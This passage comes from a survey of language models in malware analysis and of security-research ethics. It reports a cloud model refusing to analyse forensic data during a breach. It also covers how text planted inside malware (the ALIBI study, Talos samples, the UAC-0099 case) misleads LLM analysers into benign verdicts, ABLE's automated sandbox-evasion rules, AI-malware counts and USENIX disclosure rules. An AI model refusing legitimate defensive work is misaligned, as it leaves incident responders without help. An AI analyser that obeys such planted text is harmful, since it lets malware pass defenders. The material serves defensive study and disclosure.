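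Language models can also identify the techniques a program uses. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (Xuan and Xu, 2026) describes a system that recovered 85.7% of the techniques experts had documented in reports. Its output also included an average of 10.5 techniques per program that the experts had not listed.

### A shared test set for recovered code

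In *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (June 2026), Efe and Raina tested whether a model classifies malware better with code from two decompilers than from one. They compiled 50 harmless and 50 malicious programs, ran each through both decompilers, and used five fairly small models to classify them. They chose cheap models because a company may have to check many files. The table gives the models' F1 scores, which fall with both missed malware and false alarms.

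| Model | Better single decompiler | Both decompilers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75.0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 35B | 79.5% | 78.0% |

Most errors were missed malware, and the second decompiler's output sometimes revealed what the first had obscured. The benefit may not extend to stronger models. Efe and Raina ran Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison, and it scored 90.3% with one decompiler's output but 85.4% with both.

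These scores do not show that the method is ready for a real network. With only 50 harmless programs in the test, one false alarm means a false-alarm rate of 2%, while companies want 0.1% or less. The models also output only yes or no, so an operator has no threshold to tighten. More than half of the malicious programs came from two well-known families, and none had the packing or disguise that real malware often has. The malware's source code was already public, so the models may have been trained on some of it.

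Efe and Raina released the recovered code, their evaluation code and their prompts. All but one of the malicious programs were public samples of documented families, and the exception was a simple keylogger that used a long-known technique. They argued that the material "contains no new offensive functionality" and that its value for reproducing the results outweighed the marginal risk. They conceded that someone could design malware to evade a classifier like theirs.

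Efe and Raina's argument is convincing for the malware itself, because an attacker who wants one of these programs would do better with the public original than with an imperfect reconstruction. They could also share both halves of their test set. Their harmless programs were original utilities, which avoided the copyright problem that had kept harmless files out of EMBER and SOREL-20M.

Even without offensive code, the prompts pose some dual-use risk, because an attacker could use them to set up the same classifier and privately test malware on it. They give an attacker little extra help in this case, since the main prompt contains little more than definitions of malicious and harmless code and a request for a decision. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) likewise defends its plan to publish prompts by arguing that they are too unsophisticated to help attackers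 much. That defence would be weaker for a commercial product's prompt, which an attacker could use to practise evading a system that people rely on.

### Exposing hidden behaviour with a local model

*A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) introduces ABLE, a system for examining malware that stops early when it detects a sandbox. ABLE gives a language model a record of the instructions the malware executed before it quit. The model looks for the check that made the malware quit and writes a rule telling the sandbox to intervene there. The sandbox then runs the malware again, and if the rule fails, the model receives a report of what happened and revises the rule, for up to three rounds in all.

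The May paper tested ABLE on 334 Windows malware samples that other tools had marked as evasive. ABLE exposed new behaviour in 264, or 79%. This figure combines results from four models, each with four styles of prompt. The best single combination succeeded on only 92 samples, or about 28%, so the result depends heavily on trying many approaches. Feedback also helped, with 186 successes in the first round and 78 more in later rounds.

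Sui and colleagues counted a success when a rule took effect, the sandbox reported behaviour it had not reported before, and the run did not crash. The most common new behaviour, seen in 109 samples, was a check of the keyboard layout, which is harmless by itself. Each sample ran about 41 times on average, so it had many chances to do something new. Other discoveries were more useful, such as the network addresses in one program's settings, which defenders can search for and block.

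The experiment took about 765 hours, a rate of roughly ten samples a day on one machine. A system this slow suits samples that someone has already picked out as important.

Sui and colleagues ran all four models on their own computer. They wrote that this greatly reduced the risk of producing or releasing live malware, compared with using online models. Running the models locally does keep the samples and the models' output inside the laboratory. But it offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because nobody supervises a model on a private machine, whereas a cloud provider can monitor requests and block some of them.

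Local models also have a practical advantage for defenders, because a provider's safeguards cannot interrupt their work. During a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, according to Cisco Talos' *the story behind the intelligence*. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, calls this a "safety penalty".

The paper describes ABLE as open source. In their ethics statement, Sui and colleagues point out that its rules work only inside analysis sandboxes with a debugger and cannot be used to attack ordinary software. They do not discuss whether malware authors could run ABLE on their own programs to learn which checks are easiest to defeat. Malware authors can already learn a good deal without it. Sui and colleagues also tested four major sandboxes with a public collection of 228 checks, and 17 of them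 worked against at least one sandbox. ABLE would help automate this kind of testing, while giving defenders a way to examine malware whose behavior they could otherwise barely observe.

### Misleading the analyst

Attackers control much of the text inside their malware, and a language model used to detect malware receives some of that text as evidence. *ALIBI*, published in September 2026 by four researchers at 78ResearchLab in Seoul, reports that such text can mislead the model into giving malware a milder verdict.

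The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 50 malicious Windows programs and 40 malicious Linux programs, asking each model once about each file. Before they added any text, Gemini labelled only 35 of the 50 Windows programs malicious, and the researchers measured the attack on those 35. In the table, "downgraded" means any label below malicious, including benign.

| Model | Windows: called benign | Windows: downgraded | Linux: called benign | Linux: downgraded |
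|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

A downgrade from malicious to suspicious can matter, because staff usually look at the most serious alerts first. But the Windows figures for GPT and Claude probably overstate the effect, because the researchers counted downgrades from Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT rated nine files suspicious with or without the added text. The researchers also tested few samples, and a system that selected different evidence from each file might give different results.

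The attack was designed to defeat only the language model, not a sandbox, a check of the file's digital signature or a human expert. As a side effect, the changes to the files weakened conventional detection. Windows Defender missed 10 of the 39 Windows programs it had originally detected. A misled model is most dangerous where a company uses the model's verdict to decide which files receive any further attention.

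As a first defence, the researchers told Gemini to treat text from the file as attacker-controlled and to doubt what a program claims about itself. In a new comparison, the number of malicious files it classified as benign fell from 29 of 35 to 15 of 35, which is still 43%. Choi, also the first author of *ALIBI*, included a similar warning in *MARS*, where the prompts mark text from the file as untrusted.

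*ALIBI* therefore mainly recommends separating verified facts from claims that an attacker could have written. If a program names its maker, for example, ordinary software should check the digital signature and label the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted before passing it to the model. The researchers did not build and test a complete system of this kind, so its benefit is unmeasured. *Malaika* (2026), which studies a different malware analyser, reaches the compatible conclusion that reliability depends on how a model's reasoning is tied to evidence as well as on the model's ability.

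The researchers withheld the attack code, the malware samples, and any generator of ready-to-copy text. They also did not upload their altered malware to VirusTotal or similar services. This avoided circulating the files more widely, but it also meant that antivirus companies did not receive them, although they had received LLMalMorph's variants.

### How often malware authors target AI analysis

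Malware authors were already trying to mislead AI analysts before *ALIBI* appeared. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, October 2026) reports 84 distinct samples from four malware families, all containing text meant to influence automated analysis. Talos collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026.

Talos found them with CAIRN, a research tool that it has since released. CAIRN searches information about files, such as extracted text, sandbox reports and antivirus labels, without downloading or running the files. It uses up to 24 filters to find possible cases, including one that looks for text addressed to AI systems (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). It then sorts the results by how strongly they suggest that the AI-related material has a real function.

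The 84 samples prove that the practice exists, but they came from a targeted search, which cannot show what share of all malware uses it. The filters will miss text their designers did not expect, so the true number is probably higher. Still, 84 confirmed samples in 19 months is very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of malicious files that appear each day. Samples from the same family are related, so the 84 samples do not represent 84 independent decisions to try the idea.

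UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, has also put text in a file to try to stop an AI scanner from examining the rest of it. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* described the case in September 2026, after researchers at the security company ESET found it in an attack on a Ukrainian target. The case shows the group's intent, but not that the text fooled any scanner.

In tests, the best techniques Talos found steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Adding text takes an attacker almost no effort, so even a method that usually fails may be worth including if the rest of the malware functions as before. The figure is not directly comparable with the results in *ALIBI*, which come from different text and a different measure of success.

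Fetterman also stresses that such text is always detectable, because it has to be readable for a model to process it. That helps defenders who know what to look for. But harmless programs also contain plenty of descriptive text, so finding text is much easier than deciding whether it is deceptive. A filter that flagged too much of it would raise too many false alarms.

He advises defenders to keep using AI tools but to build them so that they treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. *ALIBI* goes further in its advice because that evidence can be false.

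### Whether abstract description protects anyone

Attackers already knew of the general weakness when *ALIBI* came out, so keeping its existence secret would have protected nobody. Withholding the exact text is easier to defend. The best evidence for doing so comes from Talos, which over 15 months found one piece of text copied word for word in nine further scripts from at least four separate actors. Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, reports that Talos traced one such text, apparently the same one, to a named instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The text then turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real attack.

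Some attackers evidently copy wording they find instead of writing their own. Text that had worked on 30 of 35 files would have appealed to them, at least if they expected to face the same model. These attackers fit Shevlane and Dafoe's middle range because they can use a finished product but might not produce one as good. Leaving the text out of the paper probably denied them something they could have used.

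Defenders can search for copied text. Talos recognised the nine scripts because their authors had not changed a word, and it printed the text in its report. If the *ALIBI* researchers had published a single example, security companies could soon have added it to their filters. A generator would be more dangerous because it could produce different wording for every file, leaving no fixed phrase to find. The case for withholding the generator is therefore stronger than the case for withholding one example.

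An abstract description gives much less protection against a skilled attacker. *ALIBI* still explains the principles behind its design, and anyone can pay to use a commercial model and test ideas on it. As with MalGuise, withholding the code mostly stops people who could run an attack but not build one.

Withholding the text also hurts defenders, who have to design their own tests. If a product resists such a test, its maker cannot tell whether the defence is good or the test was weak. The maker also learns little from the published percentages, because providers change their models, sometimes without notice, and a result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence about a newer model connected to different software. Outside scientists cannot check whether the attack would work as well on more than 35 files.

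The paper recommends that public benchmarks include malware with misleading text, so that developers can test whether their analysers accept false claims, but it supplies no such samples. Each team that follows the advice has to create its own, so their results will be hard to compare. EMBER was created to solve this problem for ordinary detectors.

Other researchers have published somewhat more without releasing a finished attack. *FORGE* (2026) studies false documents that mislead AI research assistants. It withholds the most effective documents and the tools for making them, but provides prompt outlines, limited evaluation procedures and a defence that others can examine. The *ALIBI* researchers could have shared their test set with companies that build AI analysers, as the Gmail researchers did with Google. But gated access is riskier for a few paragraphs of text than for a large program,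 because a recipient could leak them in a single message.

The researchers could reduce the risk by keeping the text and running the test themselves. Each company would give them access to its analyser and receive the scores and a general description of the analyser's mistakes. This would produce comparable results without giving every participant the attack. Someone would have to pay for the work and keep the test up to date, and a company that wanted to fix a particular mistake might still need to see the text that caused it.

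## Unit 42's count of AI-linked malware in real networks

Security companies are among the few who can find out how often criminals use AI-linked malware against real victims, because their software sends back records from customers' machines. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes a search of such records for 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on customers' protected machines.

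### How the count worked

The team collected samples from published research, VirusTotal and WildFire, Palo Alto Networks' sandbox service. It counted a sample as AI-linked if AI played a part in how the malware worked, how it reached victims or how its makers branded it. Ransomware driven by a language model qualified, and so did an ordinary cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its file name.

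The team then searched the company's records for each file's hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents. The records from protected machines ran from December 2024 to June 2025, and the network records from June 2024 to June 2025. Twelve hashes (3.0%) appeared in the machine records and roughly 15 to 20 in the network records. All 12 files had triggered alerts, and Unit 42 reports that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer.

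The 12 files came from five malware families, and most had only a loose connection to AI.

| Malware | Files | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, a ransomware program | 8 | Several research teams think a language model helped write it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app that gives attackers access | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application |
| Oyster, which gives attackers access and posed as a Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 links this kind of delivery code to AI tools |
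| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Earlier reporting describes an AI-enabled infection chain |
| A fake component of a Chinese security product | 1 | It arrived alongside lures that used AI brands |

(The study's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list of hashes has eight, and only eight brings the total to 12.)

FunkSec is the only family for which the study cites outside assessments that AI helped write the malware itself. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* points out that the file's behaviour in the last case did not depend on AI. The study does not describe any of the 12 as querying a language model while running. Its conclusion that the AI component "does not evade detection" therefore rests almost entirely on malware that AI helped to write or advertise, rather than malware that needs AI to operate.

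Unit 42 also infers that AI speeds up development, because FunkSec's developer built seven versions in six days. This is weak evidence on its own, since a programmer can make a small change and rebuild a program several times in an afternoon.

A count of files also doesn't measure how many people the malware reached. Recipe Lister was one of the 405 files, but it appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts.

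### The other 393 files

Unit 42 sorts the samples that never appeared on protected machines into three groups. The largest is proofs of concept, programs written to demonstrate a technique. Many were set to attack only the machine they ran on or a private network, and kept detailed error messages that a criminal would normally switch off. Some demanded ransom payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money. Many had been uploaded only once, by a university or a security research organisation.

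The second group came from organisations testing their own defences. They submitted AI malware they had read about, often several times in a short period and during office hours, to see whether their products would catch it. The third group was conventional malware with an AI company's name on it.

These clues are sensible, but the study does not include the size of each group or an estimate of how often the sorting is wrong. A criminal's unfinished draft could contain the same error messages and private addresses as a researcher's demonstration.

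The third group also fits badly with the headline. Unit 42 describes these files as real threats to people who download them, but also states that about 97% of the samples exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. The search could not establish that, because it showed only that 393 specific files did not appear on the machines of one company's customers during seven months. Some of them may well have infected other people's machines.

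### When research looks like an attack

Even so, the first two groups show how research can make the threat look bigger than it is. A scientist who uploads a prototype to VirusTotal adds a malicious file to the public collection that analysts search for new attacks. Every company that then tests its defences against the prototype makes it look more common.

PromptLock is the best-documented example. In August 2025 ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, a program that used a language model to write malicious scripts as it ran. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, had not seen it in actual attacks, and thought it was probably a proof of concept. It was a prototype from New York University. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*, the researchers had uploaded it during final testing, and ESET learned where it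 came from only after the researchers contacted the company.

ESET corrected its announcement on September 3, 2025, but the original impression lasted. In June 2026, *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* still listed PromptLock among samples "found in the wild". Google's list of AI malware, as reported in Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*, labeled PromptLock experimental but placed it beside a program that Russian state hackers had used. ESET had also listed seven files under the PromptLock name, so anyone counting files could count one university project as seven pieces of AI ransomware.

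The New York researchers had withheld many of their scripts and language-model prompts because they feared attackers would use them. Uploading the program to VirusTotal weakened that precaution, since VirusTotal shares files with security companies and other subscribers. The upload also led defenders to start discussing the threat, and Md Raz, the lead researcher, welcomed that discussion. Naming the university in the uploaded file would have avoided the confusion but made the test of antivirus products less realistic.

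Other studies could distort the totals much more. Akil and colleagues submitted 618 LLMalMorph variants to VirusTotal, about 50% more files than in Unit 42's whole collection. If analysts had recognised those files as AI-made and counted each one, that experiment would have added more files to the count than all other sources combined.

Ahi and Valizadeh (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy*, give a much larger figure, a projection that language models helped produce 50% of the malware detected in 2025, or 110.6 million detections, up from 2% in 2021. They credit the data to Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing firm, and do not explain how anyone identified the AI-assisted files. The 2% for 2021 would mean about 1.7 million detections in the year before ChatGPT's release, which is hard to believe.

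Inflated counts distort estimates of how much risk publishing research adds. If researchers mistake each other's prototypes for criminal malware, they will conclude that attackers already have the technique and that releasing another tool adds little risk. A funder who sees the same inflated count might instead restrict research that has harmed nobody.

### What the company could not count

The most serious gap is malware that nobody recognised. The search started from a list of hashes, so it could find only samples that were already known. If *N* AI-linked files reached the company's customers and a share *c* of them ended up in the collection, the search would find about *cN* files. The 12 files found would then imply about 24 in total if *c* was 50%, or about 240 if *c* was 5%. Nobody knows *c*, but it is probably lowest for the most evasive malware, because people have little reason to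 upload or write about a file that sets off no alarm.

The perfect alert record has the same weakness. It is good evidence that the company's products recognise AI-linked malware that the security industry already knows about. But it is not a reliable measure of their miss rate, because a file they missed would be counted only if someone else had found it.

Searching by hash narrows the count further, because it misses any variant that differs from the collected sample by even one byte. This is a particular problem when language models make new versions easy to produce. The 393 missing hashes show only that attackers did not send these exact files to these customers. Attackers may still have used the ideas in those files, since anyone who adapted a published demonstration would have produced a new file.

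Some AI-written malware leaves no sign of its origin and would never have entered the collection. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, told Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, that scripts written by a language model often contain tidy comments explaining each step, but that compiling code into a finished program removes them. In her current job, Kaye had not, to her knowledge, taken apart any malware written entirely by AI.

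The records also end in June 2025, 14 months before the study came out, although Unit 42 presents its finding as the current state of AI malware. PromptLock and the LLMalMorph paper both appeared after June 2025. Unit 42 does not say when it collected its samples. Any samples created after the records end could not have matched them, but would still count towards the 97%.

Palo Alto Networks sells the products whose performance the study describes, and the study recommends them by name, which is a reason for caution about its claim that existing defences are enough. However, the day after the study appeared, leaders of the same research group told reporters that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) quotes one of them, Sam Rubin, as saying that organisations are "ill-equipped to detect and to respond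 quickly". Both the reassurance and the warning could help to sell security software.

They are also compatible, because the study looked for malicious files in records from 2024 and 2025, while Rubin was talking about what attackers do with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. He described a customer whose attacker had used such a system to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses in under 10 hours, which he estimated would once have taken at least 10 days. Such an attack may involve little or no new malware, so a count of malicious files might not include it.

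### Other observations from 2026

The best comparison is Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*, which counts incidents instead of files. It covers cases from the company's monitoring service from July 2025 to June 2026, so it begins almost exactly when the other records end. Staff had tagged 86 cases as involving AI, but researchers reviewed each one and found the tag justified in only 34. Of the rest, 25 were alarms set off by harmless AI programming tools, and 27 merely contained an AI-related word.

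The researchers added four cases from other investigations, for a total of 38. In 35, the attackers exploited AI products or brands, mostly by offering fake versions of popular software. In the other three, the attackers used AI themselves, each time with a person in control. Sophos had not confirmed any case in its own records of malware that calls a language model as it runs, or of an AI agent conducting an attack with little human help.

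Counting fake AI software gives much higher numbers. Kaspersky (2026) reported in May that more than 15,000 malware samples had posed as AI agents since the start of the year. These files would meet the broad definition Unit 42 used, but they show only that AI brands are effective at luring victims.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | December 2024 to June 2025 | AI-linked files found on customers' protected machines | 12 of 405 |
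| Sophos | July 2025 to June 2026 | Confirmed incidents involving AI | 38, with 3 in which attackers used AI as a tool |
| Kaspersky | January to May 2026 | Files posing as AI agents | More than 15,000 |
| Ahi and Valizadeh | 2025 | Malware detections assisted by language models | 110.6 million (projected) |

Kaspersky (2026) also said, in a July statement, that language models can generate substantial portions of a malicious program. Its two examples were FunkSec and a 2025 campaign called RevengeHotels, in which attackers used language models to write parts of the code that infected machines and downloaded further malware. Kaspersky gave no count in the statement. FunkSec is also the most common family among the 12 files, so the two companies are partly describing the same malware.

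*Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by Huntress, a security company that monitors customers' networks, describes a single intrusion in detail. On June 3, 2026, an attacker logged in with stolen credentials and ran a script that listed the network's users and computers, then used existing programs to find and copy data. The script contained an example value that the attacker had apparently forgotten to replace, and its title suggested repeated requests for corrections. Huntress concluded that a language model had written the script.

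Huntress expects that nobody will ever use this script again in exactly the same form, so checking hashes against a list of known files would not protect against it. Its researchers could tell that a language model wrote the script only because Windows had logged the text. But they wrote that AI "isn't changing the game" in this incident, since every stage of the attack followed a familiar pattern.

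The companies broadly agree that AI makes malicious code quicker to write and that, in most of the cases they have seen, it has not changed what attackers do once inside a network. They disagree about whether it makes malware harder to detect. Kaspersky thinks it does, because a model can rewrite a program in another language, while Unit 42 says existing detection methods are sufficient. Much of this disagreement depends on the type of detector, since a product that monitors behaviour may still catch rewritten code that evades a signature.

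Such a product helps only on the machines that run it. In the clearest case of AI-written malware that Sophos investigated, the attacker entered a financial company through an unmonitored device. Security tools caught the activity when the attacker moved to protected machines. If the attacker had stayed on the unmonitored device, the case might never have been counted.

Assessments of the overall trend have changed over time. In February, Recorded Future's *State of Security* (2026) concluded that 2025 was "not a breakout year" for AI-driven operations and that most AI malware was at an early stage, which supports Unit 42's count for that period. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models by attackers, though it covers attackers' work in general, not only malware.

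Later Unit 42 reports also describe a more active threat. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) analyses an operation that combined AI with custom malware. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, November 2026) describes several campaigns in which AI agents automated intrusions using standard tools. The low count from early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about the threat at the end of 2026.

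### Tracing an attack to a published method

Unit 42's count, Kaspersky's statement and the Huntress and Sophos cases describe attackers using commercial or freely available models to write code, or using AI brands as bait. None of them traces a real attack to a published academic method for evading detectors.

Two other cases come closer. According to Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), a China-aligned group called Earth Krahang took a public demonstration of a flaw in a WordPress plugin and used generative AI to improve it so that it could search for vulnerable servers on a large scale. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used Cairn, an open-source system of AI agents (not the Talos search tool of the same name), against real organisations. Both cases show that attackers adopt openly published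 material, but the material was a demonstration of a software flaw in one case and a ready-made tool in the other. Neither case involved a method of making malware look harmless to a trained detector.

The lack of a traced case is only mildly reassuring, because investigators would have trouble recognising one. A file altered with MalGuise need not mention AI or contain any text from a language model, so it might not have qualified for the collection of 405. ESET's specialists examined PromptLock and suspected it was a proof of concept, but they learned that it came from a university only when the researchers told them. A criminal who borrowed an idea from a paper would have no reason to disclose the source.

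Security companies could look more directly by generating variants with a public tool such as LLMalMorph, working out which traces the variants share, and searching their records for those traces instead of exact files. The single signature that Hortea and colleagues found suggests such traces sometimes exist. For MalGuise, a company would first need a university partner willing to help run the search.

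## USENIX Security: rules on ethics statements and shared code, 2025 to 2027

MalGuise, LLMalMorph and ALIBI each chose what to release. A conference can set one rule for hundreds of papers, so it is better placed than any single author to limit the combined effect of many small releases. USENIX Security is one of the four leading conferences on computer security, along with the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. A programme committee of fellow researchers decides which papers to accept, and the organisers publish their conditions in a call for papers.

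USENIX, the association that runs USENIX Security, changed the conference's rules on ethics statements and on shared code and data in each edition from 2025 to 2027. The two sets of rules can conflict. An author who has built a program for evading malware detectors may have to explain both why it is dangerous and why it is not available for download.

### How ethics review reached the conferences

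Security researchers started debating ethics in print in 2009, over botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. They disagreed about whether a researcher may infiltrate one in order to study it. The debate led to the Menlo Report, published in 2012, which adapted the principles of biomedical ethics to research on information technology. It has four principles:

- **Respect for persons** includes informed consent and the protection of vulnerable people.
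- **Beneficence** means weighing harms against benefits and reducing the harms.
- **Justice** concerns the fair sharing of burdens and benefits.
- **Respect for law and public interest** includes complying with the law.

Beneficence matters most for malware research because the likely victims of a misused tool took no part in the study and could not have consented to it.

The conferences were slow to adopt these ideas. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traced the history through 99 calls for papers. USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to mention ethics, in a single sentence in 2013, followed by NDSS in 2015 and the other two in 2017. None of them cited the Menlo Report until 2022. The US Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report as archived and has not replaced it.

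A scandal over a paper known as "Hypocrite Commits" sped up these changes. IEEE S&P had accepted the paper, by researchers at the University of Minnesota, for its 2021 meeting. The researchers had sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, without their consent, to test whether flaws could get in that way. The university's review board, which protects people who take part in research, decided that the study had no human subjects. The researchers later withdrew the paper. The case showed that a review board's approval is weak evidence that security research is ethical. The same is true for most evasion studies, because they have no participants for a board to protect.

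IEEE S&P and USENIX Security each set up a research ethics committee in 2022. When an ordinary reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members examine it and ask the authors questions. The committee makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide whether to reject the paper. This system depends on the reviewer noticing a problem. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed worried that technically minded reviewers would miss ethical issues, and one suggested that the committee also check papers at random.

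### What authors wrote in 2024

In 2024 none of the four conferences required authors to discuss ethics. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers that the conferences published that year. The categories in the table overlap, except for the first two.

| What the paper contained | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
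| No discussion of ethics | 839 | 73% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 315 | 27% |
| A mention of disclosing vulnerabilities | 257 | 22% |
| Weighing or reducing risks against benefits | 159 | 14% |
| The Menlo Report by name | 36 | 3% |

Security researchers have an established routine for disclosing vulnerabilities to a product's maker, which probably explains why more papers mentioned disclosure than weighed risks and benefits. But disclosure does not resolve whether researchers should publish an attack tool. Some of the 159 papers that weighed risks and benefits considered other harms, such as harm to study participants, so fewer than 14% can have discussed misuse of the published work.

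Papers that studied people were much more likely to discuss ethics. Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 (88%) did, compared with 213 (about 21%) of the other 1,038. Many of the papers that didn't discuss ethics were theoretical or proposed better system designs, but others presented methods for finding software flaws, which attackers could also use.

The study covers all of computer security and does not report results for malware papers separately. It includes only accepted papers from a single year. The lack of an ethics discussion in a paper does not prove that its authors ignored ethics, since space was limited and they were not required to discuss it.

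Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, and the interviews suggest that researchers think about ethics more than their papers show. Several had abandoned ideas because they could not find an acceptable way to carry them out, and such projects do not appear in the published record. Most described ethics as a matter of balancing harm against benefit, but they had no common method for doing so. They often relied on instinct, experience and what they had learned from their advisers. One said that when reviewing papers, they ask authors to write about how their work could be misused.

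The interviewees saw two weaknesses in leaving ethics to peer review. Reviewers have to rely on what authors tell them. "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically," said one, who thought reviewers could tell only whether the authors had addressed the issues in writing. Review also comes after the experiments, when some of the harm may already have happened. Many supported a body that could advise researchers while they were still planning, though nobody knew who would staff it or pay for it.

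The timing problem is less serious for evasion research than for an experiment on unsuspecting developers. If the main danger comes from releasing a tool, reviewers can still prevent some of the harm unless the authors have already put the tool online.

The interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most of their colleagues. They disagreed about what to do with papers that raise serious concerns. Some would reject them to avoid encouraging imitators, while others would publish them as lessons. Most agreed that a paper should stay unpublished if publication itself would cause the harm.

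### 2025: ethics in every paper and sharing by default

For the 2025 meeting, USENIX required every paper to discuss ethics, even if its authors thought it did not apply to their work. Authors got an extra page for this discussion and the new statement on sharing. They had to cover harm from both doing and publishing the work, and reviewers could reject a paper that failed to do so, however good its science. According to USENIX's detailed instructions, authors also had to attest in the submission system that their plans for after publication were ethical.

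The accompanying guidelines were advice that authors did not have to follow exactly. USENIX discussed dual use in them without using the term. One example was software analysis that finds flaws more quickly, which helps both defenders and attackers. USENIX urged researchers to consider both effects when choosing a project and again when publishing it. It also acknowledged that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish finished work.

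The same edition introduced an open science policy. USENIX expected authors to share their artifacts unless they gave a detailed justification for withholding them. The policy's only example of a good reason was a licensing restriction. Authors could still argue that their code was too dangerous to share, but they had no wording in the policy to cite. USENIX could reject a paper that broke the policy, and could bar authors from later submission cycles if they promised to share material and then did not.

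Many authors had not noticed the new rules. Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX Security, which takes submissions in two cycles, rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle for 2025, primarily because the ethics section was missing. Omitting the section broke a formal requirement and is not evidence that the research was unethical. Over the whole year, the chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. The number fell even though USENIX had tightened the format for the second cycle by prescribing each section's title and position. Authors had apparently learned to include the section, but the figures don't measure whether they had thought any harder about ethics.

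### 2026: everyone affected, and artifacts at submission

For 2026, USENIX told authors what the ethics discussion should contain. By default they had to write a stakeholder analysis, which considers everyone the research might affect. It had four parts:

1. Identify the people and organisations affected, including the research team and society at large.
2. Describe how the research and its publication might affect each of them.
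3. Explain what the team did to reduce the harms, and which harms remain.
4. Justify the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it.

Authors could use another approach if they justified it. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the statement was missing or inadequate, or if its appendix had the wrong title.

Deciding separately whether to publish is especially useful for malware research, because a team can have good reasons to build an evasion tool in its own laboratory without having good reasons to release it. USENIX also warned authors that copying a procedure from earlier work was not enough, because circumstances and knowledge change. By that standard, the three Android studies that Ling and colleagues cited as precedent would not have been enough on their own to justify restricting MalGuise's code.

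In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), Davis, Chen and colleagues list the groups that a typical security project might affect, from software maintainers to the general public. Their list includes "adversaries", people who might use the results to carry out attacks. They point out that attackers adapt to what researchers publish, so authors have to predict how people trying to defeat them will react. They also note that when harm results from a chain of actions by several people, it is hard to establish who was responsible.

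The sharing rule became stricter too. Authors now had to make their artifacts available when they submitted the paper, so that reviewers could use them to judge it. But USENIX also added more reasons for an exception, including to prevent attackers from using an attack method "before defenses are deployed". This edition's call for papers was the first of the three to list misuse as a reason for withholding material.

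Under USENIX's instructions on artifacts, reviewers made the final decision on whether authors could withhold something. If they rejected the authors' reason, the authors had to provide the item or the paper would not be published. Authors with a valid reason to withhold one item still had to publish the rest. For sensitive material, USENIX recommended gated access through a permanent archive such as Zenodo, which lets authors approve or refuse each request. The files would then survive the closure of a laboratory's website, though someone would still have to answer the requests.

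### 2027: an optional ethics appendix and a broader exemption

For the 2027 meeting, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) "strongly encouraged" authors to include an ethics appendix but no longer required one. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and its implications, and the chairs can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, which would leave more time for those with new or substantial risks. Authors who say too little about ethics may have to answer questions during the review.

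USENIX still requires the appendix on sharing. It now accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to publish an artifact and has dropped its earlier condition about defences, but it asks authors to show reviewers the withheld material if at all possible.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
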